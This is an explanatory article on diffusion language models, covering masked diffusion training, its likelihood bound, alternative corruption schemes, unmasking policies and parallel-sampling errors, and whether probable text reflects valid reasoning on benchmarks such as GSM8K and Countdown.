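# Diffusion language models: how they generate text and whether probable text is valid reasoning

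## Language models, diffusion and valid reasoning: the basic ideas

A diffusion language model is a program that writes text by starting from noise, or from a row of blanks, and turning it into words over many steps. Most language models instead write from left to right, one small piece at a time, without going back to revise. Both kinds learn from large amounts of human writing which texts are probable, but a probable text is not necessarily well reasoned.

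### Tokens, probability and the chain rule

Language models read and write tokens. *Discrete Diffusion Models*, a survey by Yuan, Li and colleagues (2026), defines a token as a discrete symbol from a finite vocabulary. In ordinary text, a token is a word or a fragment of one, and a modern vocabulary often has more than 100,000 tokens.

A language model is a probability distribution over texts. It assigns a probability to every possible sequence of tokens, and these probabilities add up to one. The probability of a whole sequence is a joint probability, the chance that all its tokens occur in that order. A conditional probability is the chance of one token given some others. In their textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", after which "blue" and "clear" are likely next words and "refrigerator" is not.

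The chain rule of probability connects the two. For a text of L tokens x₁ to x_L, where the upright bar means "given":

P(x₁, x₂, …, x_L) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × … × P(x_L | x₁, …, x_(L−1))

An autoregressive model uses a neural network to compute the factors in this formula one at a time. To generate text, it draws a first token, then a second given the first, then a third given both, and so on, so L tokens take L runs of the network. Each token is final once drawn. The chain rule holds for any order of tokens, including right to left, so writing from left to right is a design choice.

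Jurafsky and Martin use a collection of spoken queries to a restaurant guide in Berkeley, California, to build a simple model. It estimates the probability of each word from counts of how often that word follows the one before it. For "I want English food", multiplying the probabilities 0.25, 0.33, 0.0011, 0.5 and 0.68 (the last is the chance that the sentence ends after "food") gives about 0.00003. Replacing "English" with "Chinese" gives about 0.00019, six times as much. The two sentences are equally good English, but the second is more probable because more people in the collection asked for Chinese food. Probabilities of this sort reflect what tends to occur in the training text.

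### Likelihood and perplexity

Likelihood is the probability a model assigns to a given text. Maximum likelihood training adjusts the model to make the training texts as probable as possible.

Raw likelihoods have an awkward property: they shrink with length. If a model gives every token a probability of 0.9, a text of 10 tokens has a likelihood of about 0.35 and a text of 100 tokens about 0.00003. A long, careful solution will therefore usually be far less probable than a short, careless one, whatever their merits. Perplexity corrects for this by averaging over the N tokens of a text:

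perplexity = P(text)^(−1/N)

A lower perplexity is better. Perplexity can be thought of as the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among at each token. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a language with three words, "red", "green" and "blue". A model that gives all three equal probability has a perplexity of 3 on any text. A model that gives "red" a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89 on "red red red red blue", because it gave a high probability to four of the five words. On newspaper text, they report a perplexity of 962 for a model that ignores context, 170 for one that looks at the previous word and 109 for one that looks at the previous two.

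Jurafsky and Martin also warn that a better perplexity does not guarantee better performance on a task, even though the two usually improve together. This warning applies even more to diffusion models. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) calls likelihood a relatively indirect measure of how well a model does its tasks. It also points out that diffusion training improves only a bound on the likelihood, so likelihood figures for diffusion and autoregressive models are not directly comparable.

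### Learning to undo a corruption

Diffusion first became popular in image generation. *Structured Denoising Diffusion Models in Discrete State-Spaces* (Austin, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) describes a diffusion model as a chain of steps that learns to reverse a fixed "forward process", which gradually corrupts the training data into pure noise. For a photograph, the forward process adds a little random noise to every pixel and repeats this until nothing of the picture remains. The network learns to remove the noise, and can then turn pure noise into a new picture.

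This is harder to do with text, because a word such as "kettle" can't be made slightly noisy. Researchers have found two ways around the problem. Continuous diffusion turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and adds noise to the numbers. Discrete diffusion corrupts the tokens themselves, by swapping them for random ones or hiding them. Hiding is the most common choice in large models today, and a model that learns to restore hidden tokens is called a masked diffusion model. Its network, the denoiser, receives a partly hidden text and predicts the missing tokens. In training, the share of hidden tokens varies from almost none to nearly all.

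To write something new, the program starts with blanks only. An invented run of three steps might go like this:

```
start    ____  ____    ____  ____   ____  ____  ____    ____
step 1   The   ____    was   ____   so    ____  ____    ____
step 2   The   kettle  was   ____   so    she   filled  it
step 3   The   kettle  was   empty  so    she   filled  it
```

The model generated "filled" before "empty", so the end of the sentence helped determine its middle. An autoregressive model would have had to generate "empty" first and then a continuation that fits. A masked diffusion model can fill positions in any order, called the reveal order, and can fill several at the same step.

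Austin and colleagues showed that an autoregressive model is a special case of discrete diffusion. If the corruption process hides tokens one at a time from right to left, reversing it restores them one at a time from left to right, and the diffusion training objective becomes the ordinary autoregressive one.

### A short history

Diffusion for text began in 2021 with discrete methods. Austin and colleagues compared several ways of corrupting text and got their best results from hiding tokens. On a test of Wikipedia text, however, their model needed up to 1.45 bits per character (a logarithmic measure of perplexity), while an autoregressive network of the same depth needed 1.23. *Diffusion-LM Improves Controllable Text Generation* (Li, Thickstun and colleagues, 2022) took a continuous approach, starting from random vectors and refining them into vectors that represent words. Several similar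 models followed that year, but Dieleman, a DeepMind researcher who worked on two of them, recalls in *Continuous diffusion language models* (2026) that virtually all new work after 2023 was discrete. Dieleman speculates that ChatGPT had turned attention from elegance to raw performance, just as a 2023 measurement found a continuous model 64 times less efficient to train than an autoregressive one.

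The first large diffusion language models came in 2025. Nie and colleagues trained LLaDA, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), on 2.3 trillion tokens. It roughly matched Meta's autoregressive LLaMA3 of the same size across 15 standard benchmarks. In 2026 researchers returned to continuous methods. *Continuous Diffusion Rivals Discrete in Language Modeling* reports that LangFlow, a small continuous model, had a perplexity of 24.6 on a collection of web text, against 23.2 for a masked model (lower is better). Discrete diffusion was still the dominant approach in May, according to *ELF* (2026), a paper on a continuous method. By October, Chavan, Lee and colleagues had adapted an autoregressive model into a continuous one with 8 billion parameters, described in *Large Flow Language Models* (2026).

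### Fluent, correct, valid

Three properties of a text are easy to confuse. A text is fluent if it reads like competent writing. Its answer is correct if the final result matches the true one. Its reasoning is valid if each step follows from the problem statement and the steps before it.

Take a school problem. Ben has 3 bags with 6 marbles in each, and he gives away 9 marbles. How many are left? The answer is 9. Here is one solution:

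1. Ben starts with 3 × 6 = 18 marbles.
2. Giving marbles away leaves half of them.
3. So Ben has 18 ÷ 2 = 9 marbles left.

The text is fluent, its two calculations are right and so is its answer. Line 2 is still nonsense. Nothing in the problem supports it, and it does no harm only because 9 happens to be half of 18. Had Ben given away 6 marbles, the same reasoning would have produced 9 again, and the true answer would have been 12. Here is another solution:

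1. Ben starts with 3 + 6 = 9 marbles.
2. He gives away 9, so 9 − 9 = 0.
3. Ben has no marbles left.

This solution reads just as smoothly, and its sums are again calculated correctly. But the first line adds where it should multiply, and the answer is wrong. Conversely, a solution can have broken grammar but valid steps.

If every step follows from a well-posed problem and the reasoning is carried through to the end, the answer must be right. But a right answer can also come from invalid reasoning, as line 2 of the first solution shows. The share of right answers is therefore roughly an upper limit on the share of validly reasoned solutions. It can be much higher than that share, but it can be lower only by accident, such as when a marking script misses a right answer or a text breaks off before the end.

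The central question about diffusion language models is whether the texts that such a model finds most probable tend to be validly reasoned. There is some reason to hope so, because most worked solutions in print are sound, and a model that predicts them well has to get many next steps right. But training rewards matching what people write, and both marble solutions consist of common phrases. "Most probable" also needs defining for a diffusion model, since the texts it produces depend on the reveal order and the number of steps as well as on the trained network.

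### The benchmarks and what they check

Experiments on this question often use the same four sets of problems. *d2*, which presents a method for training diffusion models to reason, groups the first two below as mathematical reasoning and the other two as logical reasoning.

- GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems much like the one about Ben; the test set has 1,319 of them.
- MATH-500 is a selection of 500 competition problems from seven areas of mathematics, among them algebra, geometry and number theory.
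- Sudoku asks for a grid in which every row, column and box contains each digit exactly once, either in a small 4×4 version with the digits 1 to 4 or in the familiar 9×9 one.
- Countdown gives a few numbers and a target, and asks for a calculation that uses the numbers to reach the target.

*d-TreeRPO* (2025) includes a small Countdown example in its instructions to the model, which is to make 5 from 2, 3 and 4. One solution is 2 × 4 − 3. Puzzle sizes vary a good deal between papers, so two Countdown scores may not be comparable. *Think First, Diffuse Fast* (2026) uses three numbers for Countdown and 4×4 grids for Sudoku, while *Hierarchical Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses four or five numbers and 9×9 grids with about 24 digits filled in at the start.

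The label "reasoning" on all four sets refers to what the problems require of a solver, not what the marking checks. *See Every Block Once* (2026) describes a typical marking procedure. On GSM8K, a script extracts the number from the model's response and compares it with the correct integer, so the first marble solution would get full marks. On Countdown, the script checks that the final expression uses each given number exactly once and reaches the target. On Sudoku, it checks the finished grid. *d-TreeRPO* prompts the model to write out its working step by step and put the answer in a separate field, but a script of this kind never reads the working.

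The answers to the two puzzles can at least be checked directly. Anyone can confirm that 2 × 4 − 3 makes 5 without knowing how the model produced it, but nobody can tell from a bare "9" on GSM8K whether line 2 was sound. Even so, a correct expression can follow muddled working.

*Hierarchical Continuous Diffusion Language Models* goes further with Countdown and checks the whole chain of calculations. Each step may use only the four basic operations and numbers that are still available, whether given or produced by earlier steps. Each given number may be used only once, divisions must be exact, and the final result must equal the target. For example, if 2, 3 and 4 are available and the target is 5, the chain 2 × 4 = 8, 8 − 3 = 5 passes. One invalid step fails the whole chain, even if the final result is correct, but a valid chain can differ from the solution in the dataset. Scores like this,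 which measure whether steps are valid, are much rarer than scores that count right answers.

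## How a masked diffusion model is trained

In pre-training, the first and longest phase, the denoiser is trained only to restore the hidden tokens of ordinary text. This phase uses no answer keys and does not check reasoning.

### One training step

A single step of LLaDA's pre-training, as Nie and colleagues describe it, goes like this:

1. Draw a text x from the training data. Nearly all of LLaDA's training texts are 4,096 tokens long.
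2. Draw a masking level t at random between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.
3. Go through the text and hide each token with probability t, independently of the others. A special mask symbol takes its place.
4. Run the denoiser once. For every hidden position it outputs a probability for each token in the vocabulary.
5. At each hidden position, look up the probability of the true token and take its negative logarithm. Add these numbers up and divide by t. The result is the loss.
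6. Adjust the network's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

The negative logarithm of a probability is 0 when the probability is 1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. This way of scoring predictions is called cross-entropy.

Take the three-token text "Kettles boil water". Suppose step 3 hides "boil" and "water", and the denoiser gives the true tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8. The two losses are −ln 0.5 = 0.693 and −ln 0.8 = 0.223, which add up to 0.916. If t was 0.5, dividing the sum by t gives 1.83. The loss depends only on the probabilities of the original tokens, so any probability the denoiser put on "heat" did not lower it, even though "Kettles heat water" is also true.

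*Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) explains that dividing by t compensates for the number of hidden tokens. In a text of 4,096 tokens, about 410 are hidden at a masking level of 0.1 and about 3,690 at 0.9. Without the division, heavily masked texts would dominate the total because they contain more hidden tokens.

The denoiser is a Transformer, the standard network for autoregressive models too. An autoregressive Transformer has a causal mask, which stops each position from using the tokens to its right. LLaDA has no causal mask, so its predictions can use visible tokens on both sides.

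Filling in blanks was an established training method before diffusion language models. BERT, a 2018 model for analysing text, learned by restoring a fixed share of corrupted tokens. Austin and colleagues showed that its objective is a diffusion process with a single step, which masks 10% of the tokens and replaces 5% with random ones. A model trained at only one level never sees fully masked text, so masked diffusion training draws a new t each time to cover every stage of generation.

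### The forward process and its exact reversal

The division by t has a deeper justification, which comes from treating the hiding of tokens as a process in time. Let α_t be the probability that a token is still visible at time t. It falls from 1 at t = 0, where the text is intact, to 0 at t = 1, where everything is hidden. In LLaDA α_t is simply 1 − t, so the time and the masking level are the same number. Write z_t for the partly hidden text at time t, and use a raised ℓ for the token at position ℓ. The forward process is then:

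q(z_t^ℓ = x^ℓ) = α_t  and  q(z_t^ℓ = mask) = 1 − α_t

The letter q stands for probabilities that follow from the corruption process, which is not learned. Once a token is hidden, it stays hidden for the rest of the forward process.

Now run time backwards from t to an earlier moment s, and suppose for the moment that the clean text x is known. A token that is visible at t was also visible at s. For a token that is hidden at t, the question is how likely it is to have been visible at s. The chance of being hidden by time t is 1 − α_t. The chance of being visible at s and then disappearing before t is α_s − α_t. Dividing the second by the first gives the probability of revealing it:

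r = (α_s − α_t) / (1 − α_t)

The exact reverse step therefore leaves visible tokens unchanged and restores each hidden token to its true value with probability r. Going from t = 0.75 to s = 0.5, for example, r is 0.25 / 0.75, so the step restores one in three hidden tokens on average.

When the model generates new text, it has no clean x to restore, so it uses the denoiser's prediction in place of the true token and keeps the same r. A hidden position then becomes token v with probability r × p_θ(v | z_t), where p_θ is the denoiser's output and θ denotes its parameters.

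### From the likelihood to the loss

The likelihood of a text x under this model is the probability that generation, starting from all blanks, ends at x. Computing it would mean adding up the probabilities of every path of partly hidden texts that leads to x, which is infeasible for all but very short texts. The ELBO avoids this sum by comparing the model's reverse steps with the exact ones.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is zero when they are identical. The negative log-likelihood of x is never larger than the sum, over all steps, of the average KL divergence between the exact reverse step and the model's. (Two further terms, for the two ends of the process, vanish when the steps are very small.)

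At a visible position both versions keep the token, so the divergence is zero. At a hidden position both leave the token hidden with probability 1 − r. They differ only in the remaining r, which the exact step places entirely on the true token and the model spreads over the vocabulary. The divergence comes to

r × log( r / (r × p_θ(x^ℓ | z_t)) ) = −r × log p_θ(x^ℓ | z_t)

This is the cross-entropy at that position, multiplied by r. With α_t = 1 − t, r equals (t − s)/t, the length of the step divided by t. Make the steps ever smaller and the sum over steps turns into an average over t:

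−log p_θ(x) ≤ E[ (1/t) × Σ −log p_θ(x^ℓ | z_t) ]

Σ sums over the hidden positions ℓ, and E is the average over random masking levels and random choices of hidden tokens. The right-hand side is the loss from step 5 averaged over those draws, and the ELBO is its negative. Lowering the loss therefore raises a lower bound on the log-likelihood. For other choices of α_t, the weight 1/t becomes −α′_t / (1 − α_t), where α′_t is the slope of α_t.

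Earlier, Austin and colleagues used a more complicated formula that covers many kinds of corruption, and they added a second loss term to help training. *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Sahoo, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2024), usually called MDLM after its model, considered only masking and built two facts into the denoiser: the clean text never contains the mask symbol, and a visible token is already correct. Each of these changes improved the measured likelihood. The resulting models came within 15–25% of the perplexity of autoregressive models. The paper also showed that the bound does not depend on how quickly the forward process hides tokens, because changing the schedule only relabels the same masking levels.

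### An average over every reveal order

This loss can also be derived without diffusion. The chain rule works for any token order, so one could draw a random order, predict the tokens one by one in that order, and add up the losses. A model trained this way on all orders is an any-order autoregressive model. Its loss is the average of this sum over all L! orders of a text with L tokens.

"Kettles boil water" has six orders. Two of them begin with "Kettles". In one the next token is "boil", with a loss of 0.693, and in the other it is "water", with a loss of 0.223. The average for this second step is 0.458, which is the 0.916 from before divided by the two hidden tokens. A single run of the denoiser has served both orders. The same holds for longer texts: when n tokens are hidden, each of them comes next in an equal share of the orders, so the average over orders is

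Σ over n from 1 to L of: (1/n) × (the summed loss on the hidden tokens, averaged over all ways to hide n of them)

Masked diffusion puts the same weight of 1/n on the case where n tokens are hidden. For example, in a text of three tokens, the chance of hiding exactly two at masking level t is 3t²(1 − t). Dividing by t gives 3t(1 − t), which averages 1/2 over t from 0 to 1. The same calculation gives 1 for n = 1 and 1/3 for n = 3. The weights match for texts of any length.

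*Autoregressive Diffusion Models* (Hoogeboom, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2021) starts from predicting tokens in random order and derives training on masked text, which it describes as training a collection of BERTs, one for each number of hidden tokens. *Your Absorbing Discrete Diffusion Secretly Models the Conditional Distributions of Clean Data* (Ou, Nie and colleagues, 2024) proves the equivalence starting from masked diffusion. The equivalence holds only if the denoiser receives neither t nor the order as an extra input. LLaDA's denoiser meets this condition because its only input is the partly hidden text.

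The any-order view also explains why the loss is only a bound. If generation picks its order at random, the likelihood of a text is the average of the probabilities that the different orders give it. The loss averages their logarithms instead. Say there are just two orders, which give a text probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3. The true likelihood is 0.2, with a negative logarithm of 1.61, while the average loss is 1.75. A perfect denoiser would give the same probability under every order and the gap would close. (For generation with a fixed rule for choosing positions, Turok, Schiff and colleagues (2026), in *DUEL*, compute the likelihood exactly.)

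### What learning every order costs

Masked diffusion models need roughly 16 times as much computation as autoregressive ones to reach the same loss. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Accelerating the Training of Masked Diffusion Language Models*, traced this to predicting words without their neighbours, since most of the information about a word is in the nearby text. They trained three autoregressive models for a million steps on short English texts. One always predicted words from left to right, one used a single scrambled order throughout, and one drew a new random order each time. The left-to-right model did far better than the other two, which ended up level with each other, so the variety of orders matters little.

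Much of a masked model's training effort is therefore wasted. When every token is hidden, the best possible prediction is the overall frequency of each word. Hong and colleagues' model had learned this within the first 10,000 of a million training steps, but it kept getting such examples. When almost everything is visible, tokens far from the blank add very little to the prediction. Drawing intermediate masking levels more often let the model reach the same loss on unseen text up to about four times faster.

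### Other ways to corrupt a text

Masking is one of several ways to corrupt text. Austin and colleagues describe a corruption by a table of the probabilities that each token turns into each other token. The simplest alternative to masking is random replacement, often called uniform noise. Each token survives with probability α_t and is otherwise replaced by a token drawn at random from the whole vocabulary, so "Kettles boil water" might become "Kettles seven water".

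Nothing in the corrupted text shows that "seven" is a replacement, so the denoiser has to work out which tokens are original as well as what the others should be. This is harder than filling in masked tokens. In Austin and colleagues' test on Wikipedia text, the model needed up to 1.61 bits per character with random replacement and up to 1.45 with masking.

In return, the model can correct its earlier mistakes during generation. It starts from a row of random tokens and can change any of them at any step. Under plain masking, a token never changes after the model reveals it, unless the sampler adds a remasking step. This matters because the visible tokens in masked training always come from a real text, whereas in generation they are the model's own earlier predictions, mistakes included. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic DLM+*, analyse the choice as a trade-off between corruption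 that is easy to learn to undo and corruption that leaves room for repair. They cite recent studies in which random replacement scales better than masking when data and computation are plentiful.

#### Learning ratios instead of tokens

In *Discrete Diffusion Modeling by Estimating the Ratios of the Data Distribution*, Lou, Meng and Ermon (2023) train the network to predict a ratio of probabilities instead. Their model, SEDD (score entropy discrete diffusion), estimates p_t(y)/p_t(x), where x is the current noisy text and y is a text that differs from it in one token. The ratio is how many times more probable y is than x among texts corrupted to level t. If x is "Kettles seven water" and y is "Kettles boil water", the ratio should be large.

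Generation needs only these ratios. To reverse the corruption, the model changes x into y at the forward process's rate for changing y into x, multiplied by the ratio. It therefore moves to more probable texts more often than to less probable ones. Estimating the ratio for every other text is infeasible, since a vocabulary of V tokens allows V^L texts of length L. But the forward process changes one token at a time, so, as *Efficient Perplexity Bound and Ratio Matching in Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) explains, the model needs ratios only for texts that differ from x by one token. There are about L × V of these, and the network can output them all in one run.

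If ρ is the true ratio and s the network's estimate, the loss for one pair of texts is

s − ρ log s + ρ(log ρ − 1)

This is zero when s equals ρ and positive otherwise. For a true ratio of 4, an estimate of 2 gives a loss of 0.77 and an estimate of 8 gives a loss of 1.23. An earlier method used the squared error, which does too little to rule out estimates of zero or below, though a ratio of probabilities is always positive. The logarithm in this loss prevents such estimates. The true ratio is unknown because it depends on the distribution of all texts. Lou and colleagues proved that replacing it with the ratio for a single known clean text, which follows directly from the corruption process, leads to the same best estimate. Their loss also gives a bound on the likelihood. SEDD cut perplexity by 25–75% compared with earlier diffusion language models and did better than GPT-2, an autoregressive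 model of similar size.

SEDD comes in a random-replacement version and a masking version, and the second turns out to be familiar. Ou and colleagues showed that under masking the ratio for filling a blank with token v is

α_t / (1 − α_t) × (probability of v given the visible tokens)

The first factor is a known number, so the network learns the same thing as an ordinary denoiser. Generation also works the same way, starting from blanks and leaving filled positions unchanged. In the random-replacement version, the sampler can use the ratios to change a token anywhere in the text. In both versions, the sampler updates all positions together at each step, since changing them one by one would be slow.

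#### Corrupting towards similar words

A third kind of corruption replaces a token with one of similar meaning, so that "kettle" might become "pot" before it becomes a less related word. Tokens count as similar if the vectors that represent them inside a network are close together. Austin and colleagues tried a version of this in 2021 and got 1.59 bits per character, hardly better than random replacement. Jiang and colleagues later tried a corruption that favours similar tokens at low noise and spreads out over the whole vocabulary as the noise increases. In theory this should be a good compromise, because the denoiser has fewer plausible originals to choose from than under random replacement and can still revise tokens during generation.

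In practice, the model got stuck swapping words for similar ones, producing text that was plausible at each position but repetitive overall. The paper calls this problem a semantic basin. Jiang and colleagues fixed it by allowing occasional jumps to any token and by penalising words from groups of similar words that the text had already used heavily. With both changes, the model was competitive in likelihood and sample quality on two standard English text datasets.

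### What the objective rewards

All of these methods train a model to match the distribution of the training texts. Hong and colleagues state that, for masked and autoregressive models, the lowest possible loss is the entropy of the data, meaning the unpredictability that remains even for someone who knows the distribution perfectly. Any loss above that is the gap between the denoiser's probabilities and the true frequencies. Bits per character, perplexity and validation loss all measure this fit, but none of them measures whether an answer is right or a step valid.

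Suppose the visible context is "3 × 6 =" followed by a blank, and 95 of every 100 training texts with this context have 18 in the blank while the other five have 17. The denoiser with the lowest loss gives 18 a probability of 0.95 and 17 a probability of 0.05. A denoiser that put all its probability on 18 would always be right, but its loss would be infinite because it gave no probability to 17, which does occur in the data. The objective contains no term for truth or logical consequence. Correct arithmetic gets a high probability because most people who write down 3 × 6 get it right.

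Real contexts are longer and rarely repeat, so a network can't just memorise frequencies. It has to learn patterns that carry over to new texts. These include the rules of arithmetic, but also common errors and popular non sequiturs.

Unlike left-to-right training, random masking often hides an early step of a solution while leaving the answer visible. In the problem about Ben's marbles, the denoiser might have to fill in the line between "18" and "9 marbles left". "He gives away 9" fits both ends, and so does "giving marbles away leaves half of them". If the training text contains the second line, the loss rewards predicting it. The model therefore gets a lot of practice at writing steps that lead to an answer it already has, which is a legitimate method in mathematics but also a way people justify a guess.

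Supervised fine-tuning, the next phase, uses the same loss to teach the model to respond to requests. Nie and colleagues used 4.5 million prompt-response pairs and hid tokens only in the response. Here too, the denoiser is trained to predict whatever the response in the dataset contains, including any errors in its reasoning.

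## How text is generated step by step

A masked diffusion model answers a prompt by adding a row of blanks after the prompt and running its denoiser repeatedly to fill them in. The program running the model controls which blanks are filled first and how many are filled at once, and the same network can produce quite different texts depending on those settings.

### One step, two operations

Turok and colleagues split each step into position selection and token prediction. An unmasking policy selects some of the blanks, and the program then draws a token for each of them from the denoiser's probabilities:

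```
hidden = all positions of the answer
while hidden is not empty:
    probs  = denoiser(prompt, answer so far)    # one run of the network
    chosen = policy(probs, hidden)              # select positions
    for each position i in chosen:
        answer[i] = draw a token from probs[i]  # predict tokens
    remove chosen from hidden
```

The denoiser predicts every blank at every step, but the program keeps only the predictions at the chosen positions. The denoiser then predicts the remaining blanks again, with more text visible. Nie and colleagues describe LLaDA's loop as filling every blank, then hiding the least confident new tokens again. Their "low-confidence remasking" is therefore the same as confidence decoding, and it never hides a token kept at an earlier step.

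Many evaluations choose the most probable token instead of drawing one at random, which makes the output repeatable. The number of blanks is also a setting, and LLaDA fills unused blanks at the end with end-of-text markers. Nie and colleagues tested its base model on GSM8K with 256, 512 and 1,024 blanks, and the share of correct final answers changed little (62.5%, 64.7% and 65.9%).

Suppose the prompt is the problem about Ben, who has 3 bags of 6 marbles and gives away 9, and the answer is six tokens long. The program uses confidence decoding and fills two positions per step. Each entry below shows the top token for a position and its probability (the probabilities are invented), and stars mark the positions the program fills at that step.

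```
          pos 1     pos 2     pos 3     pos 4     pos 5     pos 6
step 1    18 .62    −  .81*   9  .74    =  .93*   9  .55    left .68
step 2    18 .90*   −         9  .88*   =         9  .66    left .75
step 3    18        −         9         =         9  .99*   left .85*
```

The finished text is "18 − 9 = 9 left". At step 1 the denoiser gave the result, the 9 in position 5, a probability of 0.55 because the calculation was still blank. By step 3 its input included "18 − 9 =" and the probability had risen to 0.99.

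### Unmasking policies

Five policies cover most of what researchers use:

- **Random.** The program picks blanks at random. This is the policy that the training objective assumes. Early samplers imitated the reverse process in small time steps, and many of those steps filled nothing. *A Tale of Two Temperatures* (2026) describes the later shortcut of filling a set number of random blanks per run.
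- **Left to right.** The program fills the leftmost blanks. With one token per step, a masked diffusion model then writes in the same order as an autoregressive one.
- **Highest confidence.** This is confidence decoding, as in the example above.
- **Largest margin.** The program looks for the biggest gap between the top two tokens. If one blank has probabilities of 0.50 and 0.45 for its top two tokens and another has 0.40 and 0.05, confidence decoding fills the first blank and the margin rule fills the second.
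- **Confidence threshold.** The program fills every blank whose top token exceeds a set probability, or the single most confident blank if none does. A threshold of 0.7 would have filled three positions at step 1 above. The number of steps varies, so easy passages go quickly and hard ones slowly.

*Learning Unmasking Policies for Diffusion Language Models* (Jazbec, Olausson and colleagues, 2025) compared four of these policies on GSM8K with LLaDA. The model wrote each 256-token answer in blocks of 32 tokens, from left to right, so each policy chose only among the blanks in the current block. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers, and nobody checked the working.

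| Policy | About 32 steps | About 64 steps | 256 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 28.4 | 46.6 | 72.6 |
| Highest confidence | 46.9 | 70.0 | 79.5 |
| Largest margin | 49.4 | 69.6 | 78.8 |
| Confidence threshold | 54.0 | 79.2 | 79.5 |

Random unmasking does worse throughout, although Nie and colleagues note that the choice should in principle be purely random. The order would make no difference with a perfect denoiser and one token at a time, but real denoisers are least accurate where little nearby text is visible, and a random policy often commits a token at such a place. In the marble example, it might start with position 5, where the denoiser gives the right token a probability of only 0.55. If the program draws "8" instead, it can't change it later, and the remaining steps may fit the rest of the text around it, producing "17 − 9 = 8 left", which is correct arithmetic but the wrong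 answer.

With 256 steps, each run fills one token per step, so the 7-point gap between random and confidence decoding comes only from the order in which tokens are filled. With 64 steps, each run fills four tokens per step, and the gap is 23 points. Most of the extra loss comes from filling several positions at once, which hurts far more when the policy picks uncertain positions.

Without the blocks, confidence decoding did worse than random unmasking at 256 steps (33.6% against 51.6%), probably because LLaDA assigned its highest confidence to the end-of-text markers and filled those first.

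### The error from filling several positions at once

Suppose the visible text is "She was born in ____ ____", and the true continuation is "New York" half the time and "Los Angeles" the other half. A perfect denoiser gives "New" and "Los" a probability of 0.5 each at the first blank, and "York" and "Angeles" 0.5 each at the second. If the program draws both tokens in the same step, it draws them independently, and the four combinations are equally likely:

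| | York | Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| **New** | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| **Los** | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Half of the outputs are "New Angeles" or "Los York". Filling one blank at a time avoids this, because once "New" is visible the denoiser gives "York" a probability of 1.

Always taking the top token doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.4 for Los Angeles, 0.3 for New York and 0.3 for New Orleans. The top token is "New" at the first blank, with probability 0.6, and "Angeles" at the second, with probability 0.4. The program writes "New Angeles", which has a true probability of zero.

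*Attention-Discounted Adaptive Sampler for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) splits the total error of a parallel step into two parts. Write q for the true probabilities, S for the set of positions filled together, and Π for a product over those positions:

model error = Σ KL( q(xⁱ | visible) ‖ p_θ(xⁱ | visible) )

joint dependence error = KL( q(x^S | visible) ‖ Π q(xⁱ | visible) )

The model error measures how far the denoiser's predictions are from the truth, one position at a time. The joint dependence error measures what is lost by treating the positions as independent. In the first city example, the model error is zero and the joint dependence error is log 2, or one bit. More training can't reduce the joint dependence error because it doesn't depend on the denoiser.

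The general condition follows from this. Parallel draws are exact only when the tokens are independent given what is visible, which for two blanks means that

P(a, b | visible) = P(a | visible) × P(b | visible)

for every pair of tokens a and b. Two blanks in unrelated sentences may satisfy this. So do two blanks that the visible text already determines: after "the city with the Statue of Liberty", both "New" and "York" are nearly certain, and drawing them together does no harm.

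Confidence thresholds work well because a few tokens that are each very probable are also likely to be right together. If two tokens each have a probability of 0.95, the chance that both are right is at least 0.90, however they depend on each other. *CreditDecoding* (2025) argues more generally that the product of high-confidence predictions is close to the true joint probability. The guarantee weakens as the number of tokens grows. In a register of twenty pupils where exactly one is absent, and each is equally likely to be the one, every blank has a 0.95 probability of "present". A program with a threshold of 0.9 would fill in "present" twenty times at once, producing an impossible register from entries that are each probable. Filling the blanks one at a time would avoid this, because once nineteen pupils were marked present, the last would have to be absent.

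*DAPD* (2026) makes the same criticism of confidence rules, that they filter out uncertain tokens but ignore the links between confident ones. It estimates those links from the denoiser's attention weights, which determine how much each position draws on each other position, and fills blanks together only if the links between them are weak. The attention-discounted sampler also uses attention weights. *Parallel Sampling from Masked Diffusion Models via Conditional Independence Testing* (2025) tests for independence more directly, by checking whether fixing a particular token at one blank changes the probabilities at another. Testing each blank in turn would take as many runs as filling them one by one, so the method searches for a set of blanks it can fill together, using a number of runs that grows only logarithmically with the number of blanks.

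### How many steps a text needs

In *Theoretical Benefit and Limitation of Diffusion Language Model*, Feng, Geng and colleagues (2025) studied how many steps a masked diffusion model needs to write well, and got opposite answers for two measures of quality, perplexity and sequence error rate. The sequence error rate is the probability that the model generates a text the target language never produces, so a single forbidden combination anywhere makes the whole text an error.

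Feng and colleagues studied n-gram languages, in which each token depends only on the n − 1 tokens before it. They proved that the number of steps a diffusion model needs to get within ε of the best possible perplexity is of the order of (n − 1)/εⁿ, regardless of the length of the text. An autoregressive model needs one run per token.

The number of steps has to grow in proportion to a text's length for the whole text to be free of errors. Feng and colleagues proved this by constructing a language for which some fixed number of steps per token still leaves an error in more than half of the texts, even with a nearly perfect denoiser. The language has 16 different tokens, and its texts consist of independent groups of five tokens. Within a group, both tokens in each pair have to encode the result of the same coin flip. As in the New York problem, if the program fills both members of a pair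 in the same step, they disagree half the time.

Their argument gives a simple lower bound. With N steps in random order, the chance that some pair in a given group lands in the same step is at least 1/N. For a text of L tokens and a perfect denoiser, this gives

sequence error rate ≥ 1 − (1 − 1/(2N))^(L/5)

With 1,000 tokens and 100 steps, at least 63% of texts contain an error. At 2,000 tokens and the same 100 steps it is at least 86%, and getting back to 63% would take 200 steps. (The true rates are higher, because each group has ten pairs that can collide.)

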